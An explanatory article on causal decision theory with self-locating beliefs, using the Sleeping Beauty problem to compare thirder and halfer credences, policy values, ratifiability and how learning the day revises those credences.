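# Causal decision theory with self-locating credences: how an observation changes the probabilities of states and the choice

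## The Sleeping Beauty problem, its histories and its states

Causal decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should take the act with the best expected effects, weighting the effects in each possible situation by how probable the agent thinks that situation is. These situations usually differ in what the world is like, such as whether it will rain. But someone can know exactly how events will unfold and still not know their own place or time within them. For example, a passenger who wakes on a night train may know the timetable but not which station is outside the window. Philosophers call beliefs about one's own place or time self-locating. An agent who is unsure of its location needs probabilities for its possible locations before it can apply causal decision theory.

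Most work on self-locating credences uses the Sleeping Beauty problem. The problem is small enough to write out completely, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists still disagree about the answer.

### The experiment

On Sunday, researchers explain the rules to a volunteer, whom the literature calls Beauty, and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her briefly only on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each awakening, they give her a drug that erases her memory of it and sends her back to sleep. So when Beauty wakes, what she can see and remember is the same whichever awakening it is. She knows the rules, but not the day or how the coin landed. How confident should she be that it landed Heads?

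In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) specifies that the drug returns Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. He notes that it is enough for Beauty to believe the setup is as described, so the drug's pharmacology doesn't matter. Beauty wakes on Monday whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the researchers could toss it on Sunday night or after the Monday awakening. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) reports common agreement that the timing makes no difference.

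Memory loss isn't essential either. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who has a perfect mental picture of every motorway junction and still can't work out that he is at the seventeenth. They also take up an older idea of the mathematician J. R. Isbell, in which the "agent" is an organisation. Its many employees act at different moments on the same instructions, and no employee knows which moment is theirs. The essential feature of all these cases is that the same decision may come up more than once for one agent, or under one set of instructions, with nothing to indicate which occasion this is.

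### Where the puzzle came from

Arnold Zuboff devised the first examples of this kind in unpublished work. Elga credits him in a footnote and adds that Robert Stalnaker, who knew of the examples from that work, named the problem. Related reasoning appears in print in Zuboff's *One Self* (1990), where a sleeper treats the mere fact of being awake as evidence about what led to the awakening.

The economists Piccione and Rubinstein published a problem with the same structure, the fifth of their examples of decision problems with imperfect recall. Chance moves left or right. The agent reaches one decision point after a left move and can reach two after a right move, and it can't tell any of the three apart. Piccione and Rubinstein gave two rules for what the agent should believe, used one of them in their analysis, and said they had no firm view about which was right. Elga argued for a credence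 of 1/3 in Heads, and most of the later philosophical literature starts from his paper.

### Two histories, three states

A *history* is a complete course of events, from the toss to the end of the experiment. A *state* is a single moment within a history when Beauty is awake and might have to make a decision. The experiment has two histories and three states. The *prior*, written h, is the probability of Heads before the experiment starts. For a fair coin, h = 1/2.

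| History | Prior probability | States it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, one awakening | h | Heads-Monday |
| Tails, two awakenings | 1 − h | Tails-Monday, Tails-Tuesday |

(Anyone who turns to Piccione and Rubinstein should know that they use "history" for any sequence of moves so far, finished or not. The unfinished ones at which their agent has to choose are what the table calls states.)

Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday differ in a fact about the world, which is how the coin landed. Elga stresses that Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday belong to the same possible world and differ only in when Beauty is in it. A complete description of that world, including every detail of both awakenings, would not specify which awakening she is in now. To handle such questions, Elga points to the philosopher David Lewis's notion of a *centred world*, a possible world together with a marked individual and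 a marked time. Each of Beauty's three states is a set of centred worlds, since each awakening lasts a while.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2, because she knows that the coin is fair. It's tempting to think that this also settles what she should believe on waking. It doesn't, and a little arithmetic shows why (own calculation, for a fair coin). Ask, for each state, how probable it is on Sunday that the state will occur at some point during the experiment:

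- Heads-Monday occurs if the coin lands Heads: probability 1/2.
- Tails-Monday occurs if the coin lands Tails: probability 1/2.
- Tails-Tuesday occurs if the coin lands Tails: probability 1/2.

These add up to 3/2, which is consistent because the two Tails states don't exclude each other. Both occur in the Tails history, so the sum counts the probability of Tails twice. But once Beauty is awake, she is in exactly one of the three states, so her credences in them must add up to 1 and can't all equal the Sunday probabilities.

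She could bring the total down to 1 by shrinking all three numbers by the same factor, which makes each of them 1/3. Or she could leave Heads at 1/2 and split the 1/2 that belongs to the Tails history equally between its two states, which makes them 1/4 each. Both sets of credences are coherent and compatible with the prior over the coin, so choosing between them requires something beyond the prior.

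The difficulty disappears if, after Tails, the researchers let Beauty sleep through Monday and wake her only on Tuesday. Each history then contains one state, and the chances of occurring, 1/2 and 1/2, already sum to 1, so shrinking and sharing both leave them unchanged. Piccione and Rubinstein make the general point that the two rules they consider are identical unless the agent is *absentminded*, meaning that it can't tell apart two decision points that lie one after the other on the same path. Without absentmindedness, their preferred rule is Bayes' formula, the standard rule for revising probabilities on evidence.

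### Observations, policies and ex ante value

An *observation* is what the agent perceives in a state. The agent can't tell apart states with the same observation, and game theorists call such a group an information set. In all three states of the basic experiment, Beauty has the same observation, that she is awake in the room with her Sunday memories. If the researchers hung a calendar on the wall, there would be two observations, "Monday" and "Tuesday", and Beauty would observe "Tuesday" only in Tails-Tuesday.

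A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every observation. Beauty makes the same observation each time she wakes, so her policy can't distinguish between the days. She can plan to answer "Heads" whenever she wakes, but not to answer "Heads" on Monday and "Tails" on Tuesday, because she wouldn't know which day it was.

The *ex ante value* of a policy is its expected payoff calculated on Sunday, which is the sum over whole histories of each history's probability times what the policy earns in it. Suppose Beauty guesses the coin at every awakening and earns one dollar for each correct guess. With a fair coin, the sums are as follows (own calculation).

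- Always "Heads": she earns 1 after Heads and 0 after Tails, so the value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.
- Always "Tails": she earns 0 after Heads and 1 + 1 = 2 after Tails, so the value is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.
- "Tails" with probability q, decided afresh at each awakening: she expects 1 − q after Heads and 2q after Tails, so the value is 1/2 × (1 − q) + 1/2 × 2q = 1/2 + q/2.

The last expression grows with q, so the best policy is to say "Tails" every time. Randomising can help in other games. Suppose the researchers pay one dollar only if the coin lands Tails and Beauty's two answers differ. A fixed answer earns nothing, because she gives it both times. If she says "Tails" with probability q at each awakening, her answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which peaks at 1/2 when q = 1/2. Her ex ante value is then 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 (own calculation). Piccione and Rubinstein, repeating a proof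 of Isbell's, show that randomising can beat every fixed policy only for an absentminded agent.

All of these values depend on h and the payoffs, but not on what Beauty believes about the day, because they are calculated from her position on Sunday. When she is awake and wants to know what a single answer given now would cause, she has to start from the state she is in. She doesn't know which of the three states that is, so she must weigh all three by her credences. Causal decision theorists value an act this way, which is why Beauty's credences on waking matter to her choice.

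### The credences on waking

*Thirding* is the rule that credence in a state should be proportional to how often that state is expected to occur. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, call it generalised thirding and trace it to Piccione and Rubinstein, whose name for it is "consistency". In the literature on observers and their place in the universe it also goes by the name of the self-indication assumption, or SIA. Write #(s) for the number of times state s occurs in the course of a history, and E[#(s)] for its expected value before the experiment. The rule is

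P(s) = E[#(s)] / Σ E[#(s′)],

where the sum in the denominator runs over every state s′ that the agent can't tell apart from the one it is in, s itself included. In Beauty's case that means all three.

The computation for any prior h takes a few lines. Heads-Monday occurs once if the coin lands Heads and otherwise not at all, so its expected count is h × 1 + (1 − h) × 0 = h. Tails-Monday occurs once if the coin lands Tails, so its expected count is 1 − h, and the same goes for Tails-Tuesday. The denominator is h + (1 − h) + (1 − h) = 2 − h. Dividing, a thirder has

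- credence h/(2 − h) in Heads-Monday, and so in Heads;
- credence (1 − h)/(2 − h) in each of the two Tails states.

For a fair coin, h/(2 − h) = (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3, and each Tails state also gets 1/3. The denominator, 3/2 here, is the expected number of awakenings and not a probability, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein warn that their formula resembles Bayes' formula only in notation.

These numbers can be read as long-run proportions. If the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times with a fair coin, they would wake their volunteers about 1,500 times: about 500 after Heads, 500 on a Monday after Tails and 500 on a Tuesday after Tails. About a third of the awakenings would follow Heads, although about half of the runs would be Heads runs. Everyone in the debate accepts both proportions, but they disagree about which should guide Beauty when she wakes.

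Piccione and Rubinstein also reach the thirder's numbers in a way that does use Bayes' formula, by including time in the description from the start. Adapted to Beauty, their description has four combinations of coin and day, each with probability 1/4: Heads-Monday, Heads-Tuesday, Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday. Beauty sleeps through Heads-Tuesday, so being awake rules it out, and the probability of each remaining combination rises from 1/4 to 1/3. This derivation depends on the four equal probabilities, which treat the current day as something like the result of a second toss. Piccione and Rubinstein claim only that this assumption is consistent with their description of the chance move, not that the description requires it.

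In Beauty's experiment, the expected counts don't depend on what she does, because the researchers follow the coin and ignore her answers. In problems where an act can end the game or lead to another round, how often a state occurs depends on the agent's policy, and so does a thirder's credence. Cooper and colleagues therefore define the expected counts relative to a policy.

*Halfing* starts from whole histories and leaves the prior over them alone. On waking, a halfer keeps credence h in the Heads history and 1 − h in the Tails history, and then splits each history's share evenly among the states in it. The Heads history contains a single state, which takes all of h. The Tails history contains two, which take (1 − h)/2 each. With a fair coin that is 1/2 for Heads-Monday and 1/4 for each Tails state, and these are the values that Piccione and Rubinstein derive from their other rule, "Z-consistency":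 if a history has K decision points with the same observation, each of them gets the probability of the history divided by K. (Halfers come in two kinds, Lewisian and double, which agree on all of this and part company only when Beauty learns something further, such as the day.)

So both camps give Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday equal credence, but they disagree about how much credence the two should have in total. The table gives the credences for four coins, calculated for this report from the formulas above.

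| Prior h | Thirder: Heads | Thirder: each Tails state | Halfer: Heads | Halfer: each Tails state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 9/10 | 9/11 | 1/11 | 9/10 | 1/20 |

The names "thirder" and "halfer" can mislead, since in the row for h = 2/3 the thirder is the one whose credence in Heads is 1/2. As Conitzer points out, "thirding" and "halfing" name methods of calculation, and the fractions in the names are the credences in Heads that these methods give for a fair coin. The difference may be easier to remember as odds. The prior odds of Heads to Tails are h to 1 − h. A halfer keeps them on waking, while a thirder doubles the Tails side because Tails brings two awakenings. With h = 9/10, the halfer keeps the prior odds of 9 to 1, while the thirder's odds become 9 to 2.

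The gap between a halfer's and a thirder's credence in Heads widens with the number of awakenings. Suppose the coin is still fair, but the researchers wake Beauty N times after Tails. The one Heads state and each of the N Tails states then have an expected count of 1/2, so a thirder's credence in Heads is 1/(N + 1). Conitzer discusses a game with N = 4, due to the philosopher James Shaw, in which this credence is 1/5. With N = 999 it would be 1/1000. A halfer's credence in Heads is 1/2 for every N, and their credence in each Tails state is 1/(2N).

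## How causal decision theory values an act from an unknown state

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, the researchers offer her a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the coin landed Tails. Each ticket earns her 40 cents after Tails and loses her 60 cents after Heads. The researchers pay out on Wednesday, so she learns nothing from the money during the experiment. How much is buying the ticket in front of her worth to her?

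A causal decision theorist values buying this ticket by what it would cause. If the coin landed Tails, Beauty also gets the offer at another awakening, but her answer now doesn't affect her answer then. If today is Tuesday, she gave the other answer yesterday. If today is Monday, the drug will erase her memory of today's answer before she wakes again. So an act at either Tails awakening affects only what happens afterwards, and Beauty has to work out the effects of buying in each state separately before she weights them by her credences.

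### Not knowing what depends on one's acts

Causal decision theory could handle uncertainty about an act's effects before anyone applied it to Beauty. Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, explains how with a cat called Bruce. His owner can brush him, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce may purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. The owner isn't sure which act would have which result. Each of the three acts has three possible results, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 complete views about how the purring depends on the owner. Lewis calls each one a *dependency hypothesis*. On one hypothesis, brushing causes one kind of purring, stroking causes the other, and leaving Bruce alone causes none. On another, he doesn't purr whatever the owner does. Both hypotheses include "If I leave Bruce alone, he won't purr", so only the whole pattern shows whether the purring depends on the owner.

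A dependency hypothesis states in full how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what the agent does now. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* points out that the framework doesn't require a particular analysis of causation.

The owner controls whether Bruce gets a stroke, but has no control over which of the 27 hypotheses is true. For this reason Lewis gives each hypothesis the same weight whichever act the agent is considering. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, sets out the resulting formula for the value of an act A:

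U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(AK).

The sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K. C(K) is the agent's credence in K, and V(AK) is how good the agent expects things to be if it does A and K is true.

Evidential decision theorists don't use dependency hypotheses. They value an act by how good the agent would expect things to be on learning that it had done the act. Lewis objects with a case in which someone can take a small good and may also suffer a great evil that they can't prevent. An earlier condition, also beyond their control, tends to cause both the evil and the choice to take the good. Suppose, with numbers that are not Lewis's, that the good is worth 1, the evil is worth −100, and taking the good is a sign that the evil is 2 percentage points more likely. Learning that one has taken the good is then worth 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1 compared with learning that one has declined it, so an evidential decision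 theorist declines. Declining only spares the person some bad news and does nothing to prevent the evil, which is why Lewis compares it to playing the ostrich.

### Where self-locating beliefs come in

Lewis deliberately left agents like Beauty out of his theory. The credences in his theory range over possible worlds, so they can represent doubt about what the world is like but not doubt about who, where or when one is. He thought people are seldom very unsure about such things, because an agent would have to lack self-knowledge in some strange way or take seriously worlds that contain close duplicates of itself. In a footnote, he adds that he had discussed such agents in an earlier paper that ignored causation, and that he trusted combining the two topics would raise no further problems.

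The merger does require one change to Lewis's theory. Dependency hypotheses must be true or false at centred worlds. In Lewis's theory, exactly one dependency hypothesis holds at each possible world. But a dependency hypothesis is about what depends on *present* acts, and the present is a different moment at each of Beauty's awakenings. If the coin lands Tails, her present act on Monday determines whether she holds a Monday ticket, and her present act on Tuesday determines whether she holds a Tuesday ticket. Two different hypotheses therefore hold in the same possible world, one on each day.

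Lewis's own account of self-locating belief provides what this requires. Milano's *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty* defends an account based on it, in which people believe centred propositions. If the hypotheses are centred, C(K) becomes a self-locating credence, and Lewis's formula doesn't need to change. So Lewis was right in his footnote about the form of the theory, but he was too optimistic about its application, because the formula doesn't supply the credences, and halfers and thirders disagree about what Beauty's should be.

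Buying the ticket on Tails earns Beauty 40 cents in either Tails state, so it doesn't matter how she divides her credence between them. If the researchers instead honoured only Monday's tickets and refunded any she bought on Tuesday, buying would lose her 60 cents in Heads-Monday, earn her 40 cents in Tails-Monday and change nothing in Tails-Tuesday. Even if she knew that the coin had landed Tails, she would then still need a credence about the day to value her ticket (own example).

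A dependency hypothesis for Beauty must also specify what she does at her other awakening, because that act may affect her outcome and her present act can't influence it. So her credences in these hypotheses include beliefs about her own acts at other times.

### The formula over states

Cooper and colleagues give a formula that keeps the question of where the agent is apart from the question of what it does elsewhere. Suppose that the agent follows a policy π. The value of taking act a now is

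U(a, π) = Σ P(s | π) × E[payoff | a at s, then π],

where the sum runs over every state s that the agent can't tell apart from its present one.

P(s | π) is the agent's credence that it is in state s, given that it follows policy π. Cooper and colleagues allow this credence to come from any theory of self-locating beliefs, so a halfer and a thirder can use the same formula with different credences. They assume that the credences don't depend on the payoffs, so Beauty can't become more confident in Tails just because Tails would make her richer. The credence is conditional on π because a thirder calculates credences from expected counts, which can depend on the policy.

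The other factor is the payoff that the agent can expect if it takes a at s once and follows π from then on. Cooper and colleagues compute it by averaging the expected payoffs of runs that start at each possible next state and continue under π, weighting each by the probability that taking a at s leads to that state. They write the act as "do(a)", a notation for an intervention. The calculation sets this one act and changes nothing else, so the act doesn't count as evidence about what the agent does at other times.

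The payoff is for the whole run, including anything the agent has already won or lost. A state must therefore specify any earlier acts that affect the payoff, even if the agent can't remember them. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which a prisoner, Theodora, wakes twice under a memory-blocking drug and decides each time whether to testify against her twin. They treat her second awakening as one state if she cooperated at the first and as another if she defected. In the same way, Beauty's Tails-Tuesday splits into a Tuesday after buying a ticket and a Tuesday after refusing one. If her policy is to buy every time, she gives the Tuesday after a refusal zero credence.

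The table applies the formula to a thirder whose policy is to buy the 60-cent ticket every time, assuming a fair coin (own calculation, in cents).

| State | Credence | Payoff if she buys now | Payoff if she refuses now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-Monday | 1/3 | −60 | 0 |
| Tails-Monday | 1/3 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| Tails-Tuesday | 1/3 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 40 + 0 = 40 |
| Weighted sum | | 33.3 | 26.7 |

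In both Tails rows, 40 cents comes from the ticket she buys at the other awakening. She gets that money whatever she does now, so it appears in both columns and cancels. Buying is better by 6.7 cents. If her policy were to refuse every time, buying now would pay −60, 40 or 40 cents, with a weighted sum of 6.7, and refusing would be worth 0. The totals change with the policy, but buying is still better by 6.7 cents.

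A halfer who uses the same formula has credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With a policy of buying every time, buying now is worth 1/2 × (−60) + 1/4 × 80 + 1/4 × 80 = 10 cents, and refusing now is worth 1/4 × 40 + 1/4 × 40 = 20 cents. So a halfer does better by refusing, although they agree with the thirder about the ticket's payoff in every state. A causal decision theorist gains from a ticket if its price in dollars is lower than their credence in Tails. The limit is about 67 cents for a thirder and 50 cents for a halfer.

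### One state or every matching state

An evidential decision theorist does a different sum. Beauty wakes with the same memories and the same reasons each time, so if she buys now, that is strong evidence that she also buys at any other awakening. Let her be certain that her two answers match. To value buying, she then imagines that she buys at every state that matches her present observation, and adds up over whole histories:

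value of a = Σ P(H) × (payoff of history H if she does a at every matching state in H).

Buying every time loses her 60 cents in the Heads history and gains her 40 + 40 = 80 cents in the Tails history. With the halfer's credence of 1/2 in each history, buying is worth 1/2 × (−60) + 1/2 × 80 = 10 cents. Refusing every time is worth 0, so she buys (own calculation).

This sum doesn't include credences about the day, but including them wouldn't change it. A halfer gives 1/4 to each of the two Tails states. Both states lie in the same history, and the evidential payoff is that of the whole history, 80 cents, so together they contribute 1/4 × 80 + 1/4 × 80 = 1/2 × 80, as before. The same would happen with a thousand awakenings after Tails, because the halfer divides the history's probability equally among its states and the sum adds the equal shares back together. The total is the ex ante value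 of always buying.

Pairing the two ways of valuing an act with the two sets of credences gives four combinations. For each one, the table shows how many cents more buying the 60-cent ticket is worth than refusing it, and the highest price at which buying would still be worthwhile (own calculation).

| How the agent values the act | Thirder | Halfer |
|---|---|---|
| At one state (causal) | +6.7, up to 67 cents | −10, up to 50 cents |
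| At every matching state (evidential) | +33.3, up to 80 cents | +10, up to 67 cents |

On Sunday, Beauty would have been willing to plan on buying at any price up to 67 cents. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer reach the same limit, because each counts the second awakening after Tails once. The causal thirder counts it by raising her credence in Tails, and the evidential halfer counts it by doubling what Tails pays. An evidential thirder counts it in both ways and is willing to pay too much, while a causal halfer doesn't count it and is willing to pay too little. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues for the same two pairings, thirding for causal decision theorists and halfing for evidential ones.

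With the thirder's credences, buying everywhere is worth 33.3 cents in evidential decision theory, and the causal formula gives the same value for buying now under a policy of always buying. The two theories differ in the alternative they compare this with. The causal decision theorist compares it with skipping this one ticket and still having the other, which is worth 26.7 cents, while the evidential decision theorist compares it with having no tickets, which is worth nothing.

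A causal decision theorist shouldn't reason that if Beauty refused now, she would refuse at the other awakening too. That conditional may well be true in some sense, but Lewis excludes conditionals that work back from an act to its cause and then forward to the cause's other effects. In his example, the owner of a cat named Bruce is convinced that stroking has no influence on his purring, but only strokes him when in a mood that makes him purr by telepathy. The owner can then accept that if they stroked Bruce, he would purr, even though the mood would cause the purring and the stroking wouldn't. Beauty's two answers also have a common cause, the character and Sunday memories that she brings to both awakenings, and refusing now wouldn't change either of those.

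### Beliefs about one's other acts

Buying the ticket was better for the thirder by the same 6.7 cents whichever policy she expected to follow. Other games are less convenient. Take the earlier game that pays a dollar only if the coin lands Tails and Beauty's two answers differ, and let q again be her probability of saying "Tails". A thirder's credence that the coin landed Tails is 2/3. If it did, saying "Tails" now wins the dollar when her other answer is "Heads", which has probability 1 − q. So (own calculation)

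- saying "Tails" now is worth 2/3 × (1 − q);
- saying "Heads" now is worth 2/3 × q.

Without a value for q, Beauty can't tell which answer is better. If she expects to say "Tails" at the other awakening, she should say "Heads" now, and vice versa. A halfer would replace 2/3 with 1/2 in both lines and have the same problem. Her credences about the coin and the day don't settle the choice, because she also needs a belief about her own answer at the other awakening.

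Cooper and colleagues deal with this by looking for policies that remain acceptable to an agent who expects to follow them. A policy π is *ratifiable* if every act that π gives a positive probability has the highest value of any available act, when the agent calculates the values assuming that it follows π at all other states. They compare this to an equilibrium in game theory, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Here, the awakenings take the place of the players.

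Always saying "Tails" isn't ratifiable in this game. An agent who expected to do it would assign a value of 0 to "Tails" and 2/3 to "Heads", so she would want to switch. Always saying "Heads" fails for the same reason. The two answers are equally good only when q = 1/2, so tossing a coin to choose the answer is the only ratifiable policy. It also has the highest ex ante value. If Beauty couldn't randomise, none of her policies would be ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this version of causal decision theory works badly for agents who can't randomise.

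There can also be more than one ratifiable policy. Suppose Beauty instead wins the dollar if the coin lands Tails and her answers match. Each answer is then best if she expects to give it at the other awakening, so always saying "Tails" and always saying "Heads" are both ratifiable. Choosing by a coin toss is ratifiable too, because it makes the two answers equally good, but it is not the best plan, since its ex ante value is only 1/4 and that of each fixed policy is 1/2 (own calculation).

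### Predicting one's own choice

It may seem wrong for Beauty to use predictions of her own choice in deciding whether to buy the ticket. If she is already sure that she will buy it, there seems to be nothing left to decide. If she can still go either way, a prediction looks like poor evidence, since she can make it false by doing the opposite. The difficulty remains even though the formula only requires her to predict her act at the *other* awakening. She can't tell the two awakenings apart, so her reasons for expecting to buy then are equally reasons for expecting to buy now.

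A defender of ratifiability can reply that Beauty can suppose a policy to test it without predicting that she will follow it. If she is a thirder offered the 60-cent ticket, she can first suppose that she always refuses. Buying now is then better by 6.7 cents, so that policy fails. She can next suppose that she always buys. Buying is still better by 6.7 cents, so this policy passes, and she has reached a decision without first being certain what she would do.

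For this to work, refusing must have a value even on the supposition that Beauty never refuses. Lewis's formula can't always provide one because, as Rabinowicz explains, V(AK) is undefined if the agent gives no credence to doing A while K is true. Lewis therefore had to assume that agents never completely rule out any of their options, and he defended this by comparing absolute certainty to a resolve never to change one's mind. Cooper and colleagues don't need this assumption, because their description of a problem includes what each act would lead to from each state, whether or not the agent ever performs that act.

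The reply is less tidy when an act affects whether the agent will face another decision. For example, the absent-minded driver can reach a second junction only by not turning off at the first. In such problems, the agent's credence about where it is depends partly on the probability of its present act, so it has to suppose something about its present choice before it can assign probabilities to the states.

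The test also gives Beauty no way to choose between policies when several pass it, as in the game with matching answers, but her memory of Sunday can help. If she decided then to say "Tails" every time, she will remember the decision whenever she wakes, so she has a reason to expect "Tails" at the other awakening. She has the same reason to expect "Tails" now, but this does no harm, because the policy is ratifiable and the answer she expects to give is also the best one available. In the game where her answers must differ, remembering a Sunday plan to say "Tails" every time would give her a reason to break it.

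## What learning the day does to the credences

So far Beauty has had to act knowing only that she is awake. If the researchers tell her the day a few minutes into each awakening, fewer states match what she has observed, so the credences she uses to weight the effects of her acts have to change. Thirders and halfers revise these credences differently, and halfers also disagree among themselves.

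### Monday and Tuesday under each rule

The standard way to take account of evidence is to *conditionalise* on it. This means dropping the states that the evidence excludes and scaling up the credences in the rest by the same factor so that they add up to 1. "It is Monday" excludes Tails-Tuesday and leaves Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday.

On waking, thirders have credence h/(2 − h) in Heads-Monday and (1 − h)/(2 − h) in Tails-Monday. When they learn that it is Monday, they conditionalise, which keeps these two credences in the ratio h to 1 − h and makes them add up to 1. Their credence in Heads is then h. With a fair coin, it goes from 1/3 back to their Sunday credence of 1/2.

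*Lewisian halfers*, who follow David Lewis, also conditionalise, but they start with credence h in Heads-Monday and (1 − h)/2 in Tails-Monday. Dividing h by the sum of these, (1 + h)/2, gives a credence in Heads of 2h/(1 + h). With a fair coin, their credence in Heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

*Double halfers* return to the prior instead of updating their waking credences. They keep the histories in which the present observation occurs at some point, rescale the probabilities of those histories if necessary, and split each history's probability among its states that match the observation. Beauty hears "Monday" exactly once in each history, so no rescaling or splitting is needed. Their credence in Heads therefore stays at h, or 1/2 for a fair coin, after the news.

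If the researchers say "It is Tuesday", only Tails-Tuesday is left. Under all three rules Beauty is then certain of Tails, whatever the prior, as long as h is below 1. (If h were 1, she would have been certain on Sunday that no such announcement would come, and the formulas would give 0/0.)

The table shows the credence in Heads for four coins (own calculation).

| Prior h, and any halfer on waking | Thirder on waking | Thirder or double halfer after "Monday" | Lewisian halfer after "Monday" |
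|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 9/10 | 9/11 | 9/10 | 18/19 |

Learning that it is Monday doubles the odds of Heads for both thirders and Lewisian halfers, because it removes half of their credence in Tails and none of their credence in Heads. If Beauty wakes N times after Tails, learning that this is the first awakening multiplies the odds of Heads by N. With a fair coin and N = 999, a thirder's credence in Heads rises from 1/1000 to 1/2, and a Lewisian halfer's rises from 1/2 to 999/1000 (own calculation).

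A double halfer has credence 1/2 in Heads both on waking and after learning that it is Monday, and so has to reject conditionalisation on the day. Heads is impossible on a Tuesday awakening, so if Beauty conditionalises, her waking credence in Heads must equal her credence that it is Monday times her credence in Heads given Monday. If she thinks that it might be Tuesday, her waking credence in Heads must therefore be lower than her credence after learning that it is Monday. For a thirder the product is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and for a Lewisian halfer it is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. A double halfer also gives Monday a credence of 3/4 on waking, but 3/4 × 1/2 is 3/8, not the 1/2 they give to Heads (own calculation).

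### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga works backwards from what Beauty should think once she knows that it is Monday. His argument has four premises.

- If Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely.
- Her credence in Heads on waking should be the same whether the researchers toss the coin before the Monday awakening or after it.
- If they toss it afterwards and she learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2.
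- Her credence after learning something should equal her earlier credence conditional on it.

The premise about Tails relies on a very limited principle of indifference, which Elga applies only to two states that feel exactly alike and belong to the same possible world. He does not assume that Beauty should treat all three states as equally likely just because she can't tell them apart. That assumption would make the rest of the argument unnecessary. Together with the premise about conditional credences, the premise about Tails implies that Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday have equal credence on waking.

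Elga argues for the Monday premise by having Beauty consider a fair coin that somebody is about to toss. He thinks it is irrelevant that the researchers will wake her the next day if and only if it lands Tails. So, given that it is Monday, she should think Heads and Tails equally likely, which means that on waking she should have equal credence in Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday. All three credences are then equal, so each is 1/3.

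The argument also works for a biased coin that lands Heads with probability h (own calculation). The Monday premise implies that the credences in Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday are in the ratio h : 1 − h, and the Tails premise implies that Tails-Tuesday has the same credence as Tails-Monday. The three credences are therefore in the ratio h : 1 − h : 1 − h, so the credence in Heads is h/(2 − h), which is the thirder's formula.

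Elga admits that his conclusion is odd. Beauty gets no "new information" on waking, by which he means evidence that rules out possible worlds, since she knew all along that she would wake on Monday. Her mind is also still unimpaired, because the researchers don't give her the drug until later. But he says she now counts her position in time as relevant to how the coin lands. On Sunday, someone unsure whether it is 1:01 or 1:02 has the same credence in Heads on either supposition. On waking, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 supposing it is Monday and 0 supposing it is Tuesday.

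### Lewis's reply

Lewis's 2001 reply starts from Beauty's Sunday credence in Heads, which is 1/2. Only new evidence that bears on the coin should change that credence. Lewis claimed that she gets no such evidence on waking, so her credence in Heads is still 1/2.

Lewis agreed with Elga that Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday should have equal credence, which makes them 1/4 each on his view. He also agreed that Beauty should conditionalise when she learns the day, so he had to accept that her credence in Heads rises to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. Elga assumes that this credence should be 1/2 and concludes that waking lowers her credence in Heads. Lewis assumes that waking does not change her credence in Heads and concludes that Elga's 1/2 is wrong. Neither can persuade the other without independent support for his assumption.

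Halfers often appeal to Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which says roughly that if you are certain what your credence will be tomorrow, you should already have that credence today. A thirder seems to violate it, because on Sunday she is sure that her credence in Heads on Monday will be 1/3. But Lewis's Beauty is also sure on Sunday that her credence will be 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, regards this as arguably the worse violation, because Lewis's Beauty knows what day it is when her credence is 2/3. The thirder can't tell Monday from Tuesday when her credence is 1/3, so it is debatable whether her Monday credence may be singled out.

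### Is Monday news about a coin still in someone's pocket?

When the researchers toss late, Lewis's answer is also hard to reconcile with his own *Principal Principle*. This rule says that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should match that chance, unless you have "inadmissible" evidence, meaning evidence about the outcome that the chance doesn't take into account. A message from a reliable fortune-teller would be inadmissible. Beauty knows that the coin is fair and that nobody has tossed it yet, so Lewis had to treat "It is Monday" as inadmissible. But Pust's *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* points out that she knows the outcome has no influence on her present situation.

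Learning that it is Monday seems to be evidence against Tails, because it rules out Tails-Tuesday, which can occur only after Tails. But it raises the credence in Heads above 1/2 only if that credence was 1/2 beforehand, when Tuesday was still possible, and whether it was is the point in dispute.

A more neutral test compares what Beauty knows on Sunday night with what she knows on Monday night. *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum 2008) makes this comparison using a formal theory of belief change. On both nights she knows the date, how the experiment works and that she wakes on Monday. She loses track of the date on Monday morning but knows it again by the evening, and she has learned nothing else about the world. Titelbaum's theory then requires the same credence in Heads on both nights, for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Since that credence rises when she learns the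 day, it must have been lower on Monday morning than on Sunday. The argument uses no principle of indifference or principle about chance, but it doesn't determine how much lower the credence was.

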